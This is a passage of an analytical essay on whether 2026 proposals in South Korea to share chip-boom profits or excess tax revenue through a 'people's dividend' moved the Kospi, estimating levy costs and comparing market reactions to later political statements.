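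The argument's weak point is its assumption that a dividend would calm people down. Voters might instead come to expect a share of the boom and ask for a larger one, in which case the dividend would increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Thorbecke gives no evidence on this. The column also cites a Pew survey in which only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with half of Americans. A backlash against AI itself therefore seems less likely in Korea than in the United States.

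Thorbecke's moral argument also applies poorly to Korea's companies. Critics had objected to Kim's comparison with Norway, saying that a private company is not an oil field. Thorbecke replied that AI developers built their systems from the writing and creative work of billions of people, often without consent or payment. That is a fair point about the developers, but Samsung and SK Hynix mainly sell them memory chips. Kim's argument that the whole population had built up Korean industry over half a century is more relevant.

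The pressure to share profits in Korea came largely from the chipmakers' own workers, and it was much more expensive for shareholders than Kim's idea. Based on Samsung's forecast profit for the year, the gap between the union's bonus demand and management's offer was 15 trillion won, or about 5.6% of the pre-tax profit that would otherwise have been left. De Palmas notes that SK Hynix had agreed to more generous bonuses the year before, which made Samsung's workers feel underpaid. The pay talks resumed on 12 May, and they gave shareholders more reason to worry about profits that day than Kim's proposal did.

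Heads of AI companies have also called for redistribution, and some have gone further than Kim. Semafor lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who have suggested some form of basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. If all such talk were a warning sign, investors would have had to avoid much of the AI industry. These executives can't pass a tax law, however, and they may lose enthusiasm once their own margins are at risk, as Thorbecke suspects of OpenAI. Investors should therefore look at who is speaking and what exactly that person would tax.

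### What a levy would cost

A company's after-tax profit does not change when the government spends tax it has already levied. Shareholders might have preferred a corporate tax cut instead, but nobody had promised one, so share prices should not have reflected it.

A new levy is different, and the expected damage to the index is roughly a product of three numbers:

*fall in the index = probability of the levy × share of profits taken × share of the index's value affected*

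A permanent 10% levy on the after-tax profits of Samsung and SK Hynix would cut those profits by a tenth, and so reduce each company's value by about a tenth. If the two companies make up 44% of the index and investors were certain of the levy, the index should fall by 10% × 44%, or 4.4%. It fell by more than that on 12 May, when it was down 5.1% at its lowest point, before anyone had drafted a bill.

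The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. The table lists four fears and the probability investors would have to assign to each to explain the day's losses. It assumes that prices elsewhere in the market stay the same unless the fear applies to them too.

| What investors feared | Fall in the Kospi if certain | Probability needed for the 2.3% closing loss | Probability needed for the 5.1% intraday fall |
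|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent 10% levy on the two chipmakers | 4.4% | 52% | Over 100% |
| The same levy, but only for a three-year boom | 2.2% | Just over 100% | Over 100% |
| Permanent 20% levy on the two chipmakers | 8.8% | 26% | 58% |
| Loss of reforms that had added 10% to all share prices | 9.1% | 25% | 56% |

The second row assumes that the chipmakers earn three times their normal profits for three years and then return to normal. With future profits discounted at 10% a year, the boom years make up half of the companies' value, so a levy limited to those years costs shareholders half as much as a permanent one at the same rate. Windfall taxes are usually meant for such years. Investors who expect a short boom therefore have less reason to fear a windfall tax than those who expect the boom to last, provided the government repeals the tax afterwards.

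Delay also reduces what a levy should cost shareholders today. The analyst Douglas Kim, who blamed the dividend for most of the closing loss, thought a payout from company profits might come only in five to ten years, once AI reaches human level in every area. If profits are steady, a 10% levy that starts in seven years costs about half as much today as one that starts now, or 2.3% of the index if it is certain. The closing loss is consistent with such a late start only if investors considered a levy almost inevitable, feared a much larger one, or were not making this kind of calculation.

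The comparison between 4.4% and 5.1% is uncertain because it depends on how the 10% is calculated. If the government took 10% of profits before tax without letting companies deduct the payment, a company with a profit of 100 and an ordinary tax bill of 25 would have 65 left instead of 75. Its shareholders would lose 13.3%, and the index would fall 5.9%. If the company could deduct the levy from its taxable profit, the shareholders' loss would again be 10%.

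The 44% is uncertain too. Jones later put the two companies at more than half of the Korean market's value. If their share were exactly half, the 10% levy would cost 5.0%. The levy would also indirectly hurt some other companies, such as SK Square, a big shareholder in SK Hynix.

Even so, under most of these assumptions the intraday fall looks too large to reflect a careful estimate of a tax. The closing loss is easier to explain, since a frightened investor could have believed for an hour or two that there was a one-in-four chance of a 20% levy.

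### What the sum leaves out

The calculation covers only the average loss investors expect. They may also demand a higher return for bearing uncertainty, called a risk premium, and small changes in it have large effects on share prices. In a common model, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate of payouts. If the gap is 5 percentage points, a share is worth 20 times next year's payout. Raising the required return by 0.12 points then lowers the price by 2.3%, and raising it by 0.27 points lowers it by 5.1%.

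Such a rise in the risk premium would lower the share prices of builders and carmakers as well as chipmakers, and all three fell on 12 May. The risk premium is therefore the most promising argument for treating talk of redistribution as a warning sign. But the Kospi closed at a record the next day, so if the premium did rise, either it fell back almost at once or good news outweighed it.

Another objection is that, in theory, a fund that owns shares all over the world should need little extra return for a risk that affects only Korea, because its other holdings dilute that risk. Korean households with their savings in two chipmakers should need much more. Yet on 12 May foreign funds sold and Korean households bought, the opposite of what one would expect if those most exposed to Korean politics were selling. A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished later that month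 attributes the foreign selling to rebalancing instead. Samsung, SK Hynix and Taiwan's TSMC had grown to more than a quarter of the main emerging-markets index.

Forced selling can also push share prices below any sensible estimate of the shares' value. Suppose an investor buys shares worth 100, borrowing 60 to do so, and the broker requires the shares to stay worth at least 1.6 times the loan, which is 96. If the shares fall 5%, to 95, the investor has to sell shares worth 1.7 to repay part of the loan. If they fall 7.2%, the investor has to sell shares worth 5.3. The extra fall of 2.2 percentage points roughly triples the forced sales, and those sales push prices down further.

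According to the same column, loans for buying shares had reached record levels in Korea, so the danger was real. Some individual Koreans may have had to sell on 12 May, but others bought far more. They had plenty of cash, as deposits at Korean brokers stood at 137 trillion won by the time of the column, about 24 times what foreigners sold on 12 May.

Funds that use borrowed money are a likelier source of the selling. A fund designed to deliver twice the market's daily return has to sell after a fall to keep its borrowing in proportion to its assets, and it usually does so near the close. Jones counts the rapid growth of such funds among the causes of the Korean boom. Domestic institutions sold about 1.3 trillion won of shares in the last two hours on 12 May, which is consistent with this explanation, although they may have had other reasons. Such selling could have made the day's loss larger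 than any fear of a levy would justify, whatever started the fall.

### Promises that outlast the boom

The most serious omission is that a dividend can start as a harmless use of extra tax revenue and later become a reason for new taxes. People come to depend on a payment they receive every year, but chip revenue falls when the industry slumps, so the government might then raise taxes to keep paying it.

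The figures from May give an idea of the risk. If the government had promised citizens the whole expected rise in corporate tax revenue, about 35 trillion won, as a permanent yearly payment, and revenue had then fallen back to its 2025 level of 85 trillion won, it would have had to cancel the payment, cut other spending, borrow or raise taxes. Covering the whole gap from corporate tax alone would have meant collecting 41% more from companies. At an ordinary tax rate of 25%, that would leave shareholders with nearly 14% less after-tax profit than before.

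This is a worst case, since a government would be unlikely to make companies cover the entire gap. But the loss is larger than the one from the 10% levy, and it would fall on every company that pays tax instead of only two. Shareholders who were relieved to hear that Kim meant tax revenue still had reason to ask whether the payments would stop when the revenue did. Kim had made excess tax revenue a condition of the dividend, but he had not said whether payments would stop without it.

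Later events made the concern more pressing. *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market* (Choi, 2026) reports that by late November the Korean market had lost nearly half its value in five months over doubts about the returns on AI investment. That loss is many times larger than the 4.4% that a permanent 10% levy would have cost. Less than two weeks later, the ruling party was promoting a cash payment to households from excess tax revenue, according to *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026). Falling real incomes were increasing political demand for payments just as investors had become less confident in the boom that was supposed to fund them.

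Goldman Sachs advised saving part of the revenue, which would reduce this risk. The Asia Business Daily editorial *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?* likewise called for stricter rules and broader agreement before the government spent money not forecast in its main budget. It cited Singapore, where the government can spend up to half of the returns on the state's investments and must leave the rest invested. Under a rule like that, a bad year for chips reduces the amount going into the fund, but the government can still pay what it has promised.

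Saving the money is safer for shareholders but much less attractive to politicians. If the government saved the entire 35 trillion won and earned 4% a year, it could pay each resident about 27,000 won ($18) a year from the returns alone. Paying it all out at once would give each resident 670,000 won. The government's August plan for the Future Fund leaned towards spending, with programmes to help young people find jobs, buy homes and start families alongside investment in AI, according to Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026).

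## How the market met later statements on sharing chip profits

If talk of sharing chip profits moved Korean share prices in May, later statements should have moved them too. Between June and December 2026, President Lee, Kim Yong-beom and the leader of the ruling party all returned to the subject, and a false rumour went further than anything they said. Some of these statements reached investors while the market was open, which makes them better tests than a post published at night. But the Kospi had also become much more volatile, and it often rose or fell by several percent for reasons unrelated to redistribution.

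### President Lee's two messages in June

Ministers had already widened the debate in late May. On 27 May the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, said he would explore a "Korean-style social solidarity wage" as a way to discuss redistributing large companies' excess profits (Yoon and Jeon, 2026, *Conflicting messages on 'excess profits' sow public confusion*). He explicitly distinguished these profits from excess tax revenue, so he was talking about the companies' own money, whereas Kim Yong-beom had denied doing so. After an outcry, the minister told an interviewer that the government had no intention of dividing up corporate earnings by force, Herald Business reports.

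Lee tried to calm the argument at a press conference on Monday 8 June. Yi (2026), in *President urges prudent approach on sharing excess corporate gains*, reports that he called for caution about sharing companies' profits and warned that pressure to do so could drive foreign investment away. This message was friendly to shareholders, but the Kospi fell 8.29% that day to 7,484.41, more than three times the closing loss on 12 May, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls Below 7,500 After All* (2026). The index plunged right after the opening, which triggered a circuit breaker, a temporary halt to all trading. Lee's reassurance is unlikely to have caused the fall, so when a fall coincides with a less welcome speech, the timing alone doesn't show that the speech caused it.

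Lee sounded quite different two days later, in an interview The Economist published on 10 June. He said that "a portion of excess profits" should go to ordinary citizens and that this needed "new mechanisms such as a basic income grant". The Korea Times (2026) reports that he also thought such a policy might require an overhaul of the tax and redistribution systems. This was worse for shareholders than anything in Kim's post, because a government doesn't need to overhaul its taxes just to spend extra revenue.

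The presidential office quickly said that Lee was not referring to "any specific company or matter", but to a challenge that the country might one day face in the move to AI. Herald Business' *Lee says odds of his own imprisonment or impeachment are 'pretty high'* took this to mean that he was only repeating his view that surplus tax revenue should be well spent, which is a generous reading because his sentence was about profits.

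The Kospi fell 4.52% on the day of the interview, to 7,730.82. It opened down 2.43% and fell as much as 6.86% during the day. Financial News' closing market report did not mention Lee, and attributed the fall to American strikes on Iran, the risk that higher oil prices would raise inflation, and nervousness ahead of new US price figures.

Financial News carried a Korean report of the interview at 2:19 p.m., while losses were widening that afternoon. Lim (2026) reports in *Foreign Investors Dump 3 Trillion Won, Institutions 1 Trillion Won* that the index was down 6.57% at 2:45 p.m. It then gained 2.2% in the last 45 minutes, and foreign investors bought back about 0.67 trillion won of the shares they had sold. So the market was recovering soon after the interview became news in Korea, but some of the earlier selling could still have been a response to it.

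The pattern of losses fits the redistribution explanation better than the pattern on 12 May did. Samsung lost 6.06% and SK Hynix 7.54%, according to Financial News' *SK hynix Plunges 8%?* (2026). If the two made up half the index, the other companies lost only about 2.2% on average, so the chipmakers did worse by more than four percentage points. There was almost no gap on 12 May. Property shares rose 3.87% and construction shares 3.17%, which is odd for a day supposedly dominated by fear of inflation, since higher interest rates usually hurt both.

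Fear about chip profits would produce such a gap, but so would a loss of confidence in AI. Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Hyundai Motor, which don't make memory chips, fell 9.09% and 6.10%. Nvidia fell 3.7% in New York a few hours later. The fall on 10 June was also smaller than both the plunge on 8 June and the 8.2% rebound on 9 June.

Any effect the interview had on prices was brief, or other news soon outweighed it. By 16 June the Kospi had reached 8,726.60, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Reclaims the 8,700 Level...Foreign Investors Buy Again* (2026). That was 7.8% above its close on the day before the interview. Foreigners were net buyers on 16 June.

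### Kim's speech of 24 June

The later statement most like the May post was Kim Yong-beom's own speech to the Kwanhun Club, an association of senior journalists in Seoul. He said that AI, excess profits and "K-shaped" growth, in which some people pull ahead while others fall behind, had arrived together with an ageing population and emptying regions. He also said that AI could make a country rich without ensuring that everyone shared in the wealth, and that Korea needed to discuss how to use excess tax revenue. As in the May post, he spoke of excess profits as a problem and excess tax revenue as money to spend, without explicitly distinguishing the two.

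Unlike the May post, the speech reached investors during trading. 김 (2026), in *[전문] 김용범 정책실장 관훈토론 기조연설…"AI·초과이윤·K자성장·지방소멸·초고령 동시 직면* published the text at 11:28 a.m., four hours before the close. The Kospi ended the day up 3.26% at 8,471.02, and Samsung, one of the two companies whose profits were under discussion, gained 9.84%.

JRJ, a Chinese financial site, reported that some analysts attributed a sudden intraday drop to Kim's speech, but it didn't name the analysts or give the size of the drop. 이데일리's *폭락 딛고 반등한 코스피, 2%대 상승…삼전 8%대 급등에 8300선 기록* (2026) reported at 2:13 p.m. that the market's gains were widening, with Samsung up nearly 8%. If the speech did cause the drop, investors still bid up Samsung, which has some of the most to lose from a levy on chip profits.

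The Kospi had fallen 9.99% the day before, its largest drop on record, and bargain hunters were buying, so the rise doesn't prove that investors were unworried. Foreigners were still selling heavily, 서울신문's *[마감시황] 코스피, 하루 만에 267.18포인트 반등…삼성전자 9.84% 급등* (2026) reports. But the record fall came before Kim spoke, and the market rose on the day he did, which weakens the case that his words moved the market in May.

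### The false rumour of 1 July

A week later a rumour spread online that the government had written to Samsung and SK Hynix asking them to set up a state-led think tank on profit sharing. The Kospi fell nearly 4% during the session. The trade and industry ministry called the story "completely untrue" and said it would ask investigators to look into people who deliberately spread it, according to 张, in *KOSPI指数盘中跌近4%，韩国政府紧急辟谣“芯片巨头利润共享”传言*.

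张 attributes the fall directly to the rumour and thinks Lee's interview contributed by keeping investors nervous. This is the clearest case after May of a journalist blaming redistribution for a large drop. The explanation is plausible because the rumour was about company profits and named the two largest companies, and because a letter from the government suggests a policy is under way more strongly than an official's passing remarks do.

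The reaction still seems out of proportion. A fall of 4% is nearly what shareholders should have lost if they had been certain of a permanent 10% levy on both chipmakers, but the rumour was only about a think tank. Perhaps investors saw it as the first step towards something much larger, or perhaps falling prices set off more selling, as they often had that month.

The article gives no closing level, no time for the rumour's first appearance and no figures for individual shares, so readers cannot tell whether the chipmakers fell further than other companies or whether the index recovered after the denial. With that information, 1 July would suit an event study better than 12 May, because the rumour was specific and the ministry denied it entirely. When Kim clarified his post, he withdrew only one reading of his idea and kept the other.

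### The Future Fund

The government's own plan for the money alarmed shareholders much less. *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom* (Yi, 2026) reports that on Sunday 5 July officials and ruling-party leaders announced a fund to invest the tax windfall from the chip boom. It is called the Future Response Fund. Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, said the country should not "squander" the extra revenue. According to the German broadcaster DW, he wanted the fund to support three "mega projects" in semiconductors, robots and other "physical AI", and data centres. He also wanted it to help people in their 20s and 30s with housing, jobs and starting businesses.

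The Future Fund and the people's dividend would draw on the same excess tax revenue, but the fund would spend much of it on industry, including the chip industry. Shareholders in Samsung and SK Hynix might gain from that spending, and would lose only if the government later raised taxes to sustain it.

The fund also grew. In late July Kim Yong-beom described it as worth several trillion won, according to 김's *김용범 "GDP 깜짝 성장에 'K자 그림자'…법인세·소득세로 청년·지역 재투자* (2026). By December the plan was to spend 38.97 trillion won in 2027 and hold about 129 trillion in reserves, Kim Bo-kyoung reports. Those reserves would equal about a third of the total tax revenue the government had expected for 2026, which Breeze in Busan's *Can Korea Turn a Semiconductor Tax Boom Into the Next Growth Cycle?* (2026) puts at 390.2 trillion won.

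There is no sign that investors objected to the fund. Share prices fell steeply in July, but the analysts and journalists who tried to explain the fall did not blame the fund. This is only weak evidence, because investors had no single moment at which to react. Officials announced the fund on a day when the exchange was closed, then filled in the details over several months, through the budget plan in August and a bill that parliament had still not passed on 1 December. Nobody repeated the claim made in May that a plan to use excess tax revenue had made the market plunge.

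### The K-Bonus

On Monday 30 November, Kim Min-seok, the leader of the Democratic Party, revived the phrase "people's dividend" in a Facebook post. He wrote that with real incomes shrinking and domestic demand weak, it was time to consider using excess tax revenue for a people's dividend or "K-Bonus". Korean newspapers immediately noted the similarity to Kim Yong-beom's proposal.

The economic figures behind the idea were poor. Household incomes had risen 0.8% over the year to the third quarter but fallen 2.1% after inflation, and retail sales had dropped 4.2% in October, the steepest monthly decline since July 2020. Kim Min-seok argued that companies should reinvest their share of the boom's wealth and the government should spend its share on people's livelihoods and the future. His wording made clear that companies would keep their profits, which Kim Yong-beom had failed to do in May.

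Newspim reported the post at 11:14 a.m., with more than four hours of trading left. The Kospi rose 6.21% that day and closed above 5,000, according to 성's *코스피, 외인 '사자' 4거래일 연속 상승⋯'5300선' 턱밑 마감* (2026). It rose another 1.21% on Tuesday, 1.22% on Wednesday and about 3.2% on Thursday, while politicians argued about the proposal. Foreign investors, the main sellers on 12 May, were net buyers on all four days.

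Analysts attributed the rise to other causes. Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities said investors now thought prices had fallen too far and were buying companies across the AI supply chain. American technology shares had also rallied, and SK Hynix appeared to be buying back its own shares. The prospect of a dividend clearly didn't cause a rush to sell, though it could have slightly held back a rally of this size without anyone noticing.

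The objections were about public finances, not share prices. An editorial in the newspaper Segye Ilbo recalled the trouble Kim Yong-beom had caused six months earlier, but accused the ruling party of being addicted to spending. Jang Dong-hyuk, who had described the May proposal as something only communists would do, called the K-Bonus populism, according to the Korean news site Insight. His party's spokesperson Park Choong-kwon called it "a bill sent to future generations" and said that handing out cash made little sense when the central bank had just raised interest rates to 3.25% to contain inflation.

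Investors may have stayed calm partly because the K-Bonus was unlikely to arrive soon. 이 reports that parliament had nearly finished with the 2027 budget, so adding a new cash programme was almost impossible, and that the realistic route was a supplementary budget early in the new year. Kwon Chil-seung, the party's policy chief, suggested that the government had discretion over about 20% of the Future Fund. That share of planned spending would be 7.8 trillion won, or roughly 150,000 won ($114) per person. But Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute pointed out that the 20% rule lets officials adjust existing programmes, not create new ones.

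The sum is also modest, less than a quarter of the 670,000 won per person that the expected rise in corporate tax revenue could have funded in May.

### Profits compared with tax revenue

| Date | Statement | Money it concerned | Change in the Kospi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Lee urges caution about sharing profits | Company profits | −8.29% |
| 10 June | Lee's interview with The Economist | Company profits | −4.52% |
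| 24 June | Kim Yong-beom's speech | Mainly excess tax revenue | +3.26% |
| 1 July | False rumour of profit sharing | Company profits | Down nearly 4% at one point |
| 5 July | Future Fund announced | Excess tax revenue | Exchange closed (Sunday) |
| 30 November | K-Bonus proposed | Excess tax revenue | +6.21% |

Leaving aside 8 June, when Lee was arguing against taking companies' profits, the market fell when investors heard that companies might lose profits and rose when they heard about spending tax revenue. One would expect this from shareholders who understood their interests. The pattern also fits the record close on 13 May, after Lee defended the tax-revenue version of the people's dividend.

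But there are only four usable days. If each had been equally likely to bring a rise or a fall, this exact pattern would occur by chance one time in 16. The market's recent direction also explains some of the pattern. The fall on 10 June followed a rise of 8.2%, the rise on 24 June followed a record fall, and the K-Bonus appeared after the index had lost almost half its value and begun to rebound.

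Two officials, Kim Yong-beom and Kim Min-seok, spoke during trading hours about spending tax revenue, one of them using the words "people's dividend", and the market finished much higher both times. That makes it hard to believe that investors simply disliked the idea. The evidence that talk of taking profits lowers share prices is weaker. It consists mostly of the rumour of 1 July, which is known mainly from one journalist's account, and the chipmakers' unusually large losses on 10 June.

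### The slide from 9,000 to 4,700

All these moves were small compared with the Kospi's decline over the second half of the year. The index reached 9,385.59 during trading on 19 June and set a record close of 9,114.55 on 22 June, the day before its record fall. On 23 November it closed at 4,708.54, down 48% in five months. It jumped above 5,000 the next day and then fell about 6% to 4,697, slightly below its 23 November close, according to 파이낸셜뉴스's *[속보] 코스피, 6%대 급락 4,697…전날 급등분 모두 반납* (2026).

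Many analysts blamed borrowed money for the Kospi's fall in July. In late May the government had allowed exchange-traded funds that magnify the daily moves of a single share, such as Samsung or SK Hynix. *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026) reports that individual investors put about 78 trillion won into Kospi shares over May and June. The index then lost 22% in July, its worst month since the global financial crisis, and circuit breakers stopped trading four times. Lale Akoner of the broker eToro called it a textbook case of a crowded trade meeting leverage. In June, Cynthia Kim reported in *KOSPI Plunges Nearly 10% After Regulator Warns on Leveraged ETFs* that Lee Chan-jin, the head of the financial watchdog, had said the government approved the funds too hastily.

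These funds started trading about two weeks after 12 May, so they had no part in that day's fall, but they make the later episodes harder to judge. They have to sell after a fall, so a rumour on 1 July could push prices down more than the same rumour would have in early May.

Doubts about the returns on AI investment are a more likely cause of the downturn than leverage, which made the falls larger but doesn't explain why they began. Hsu, Yokoyama and Kondo (2026), in *Korea’s AI-heavy market now sets the tone for global stocks*, attribute a drop of almost 9% on 13 July to new doubts about demand for AI. A few days later, a breakthrough by a Chinese AI start-up led investors to question again whether the big technology companies needed to spend so much on the data centres that use Korean memory chips.

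Investors also worried about Chinese memory makers. Kim Yong-beom, still the president's policy chief, discussed them in São Paulo on 28 July, after the Kospi had lost more than 10% in a day to close at 6,023.66. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yongbum on Stock Market Plunge* (2026) reports that he cited the stock-market listing of the Chinese company CXMT and China's progress in the machines that print chips, and said investors were asking whether Korea's lead in memory would last. The question was especially uncomfortable for Kim because his May essay had assumed that memory was becoming a lasting source of scarcity and excess profits, and without those profits there would be little excess tax revenue to share.

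Kim also said it was uncertain whether the huge spending on AI would earn enough revenue. He thought people blamed leveraged funds too much for the market's volatility, because the market was also volatile early in the day, when those funds trade less. He had a point, but he was a senior member of the government that approved the funds, so he had a reason to play down their role.

Choi attributed the November losses to the same worries about AI returns. On 23 November, a presidential adviser, Ryu Deok-hyun, said the shock might be temporary (김, 2026, *코스피 4600선 떨어진 날...청와대 “증시 충격 일시적일 수도*). The government was preparing a fund to buy shares and steady the market.

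The rebound at the start of December ended for a similar reason. On Friday 4 December the Kospi fell for the first time in seven sessions, dropping 5.01% to 5,241.55, its latest close. *'전강후약' 코스피, 5% 급락해 5200선 후퇴⋯외인 1조 '팔자'* (윤, 2026) links the fall to a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion was about 20% below its internal target. Samsung lost 6.07% and SK Hynix 6.28%. That left the index 42% below its June record and 33% below its close on 11 May, just before Kim published his post, but 24% above its level at the end of 2025.

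Lee and Cha, Hsu and colleagues, and Kim himself all explain the July slide without mentioning a people's dividend, profit sharing or a windfall tax. Small investors were furious with the government, but they blamed it for encouraging them to buy and for approving the leveraged funds. In November, an editorial in the business daily Money Today similarly accused the government of taking credit for the rise, delaying sales of Korean shares by the national pension fund, and then reacting slowly when prices collapsed.

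If investors had thought a levy on the chipmakers was becoming likely, at least some of the analysts quoted over five months should have said so, as several did within hours on 12 May. Silence in the press doesn't prove that redistribution had no effect, because journalists look for the news of the day and could easily miss a slow rise in political risk amid losses this large.

By the end of the year, falling share prices may have encouraged talk of redistribution more than that talk lowered share prices. Money Today cites a Citibank Korea estimate that households would lose about 563 trillion won on their shares in the second half of 2026 and cut their spending by about 8.4 trillion won as a result. The spending cut is close to the 7.8 trillion won suggested for the K-Bonus. Kim Min-seok proposed the bonus one week after the Kospi closed at 4,708.54, and gave weak domestic demand as a reason.
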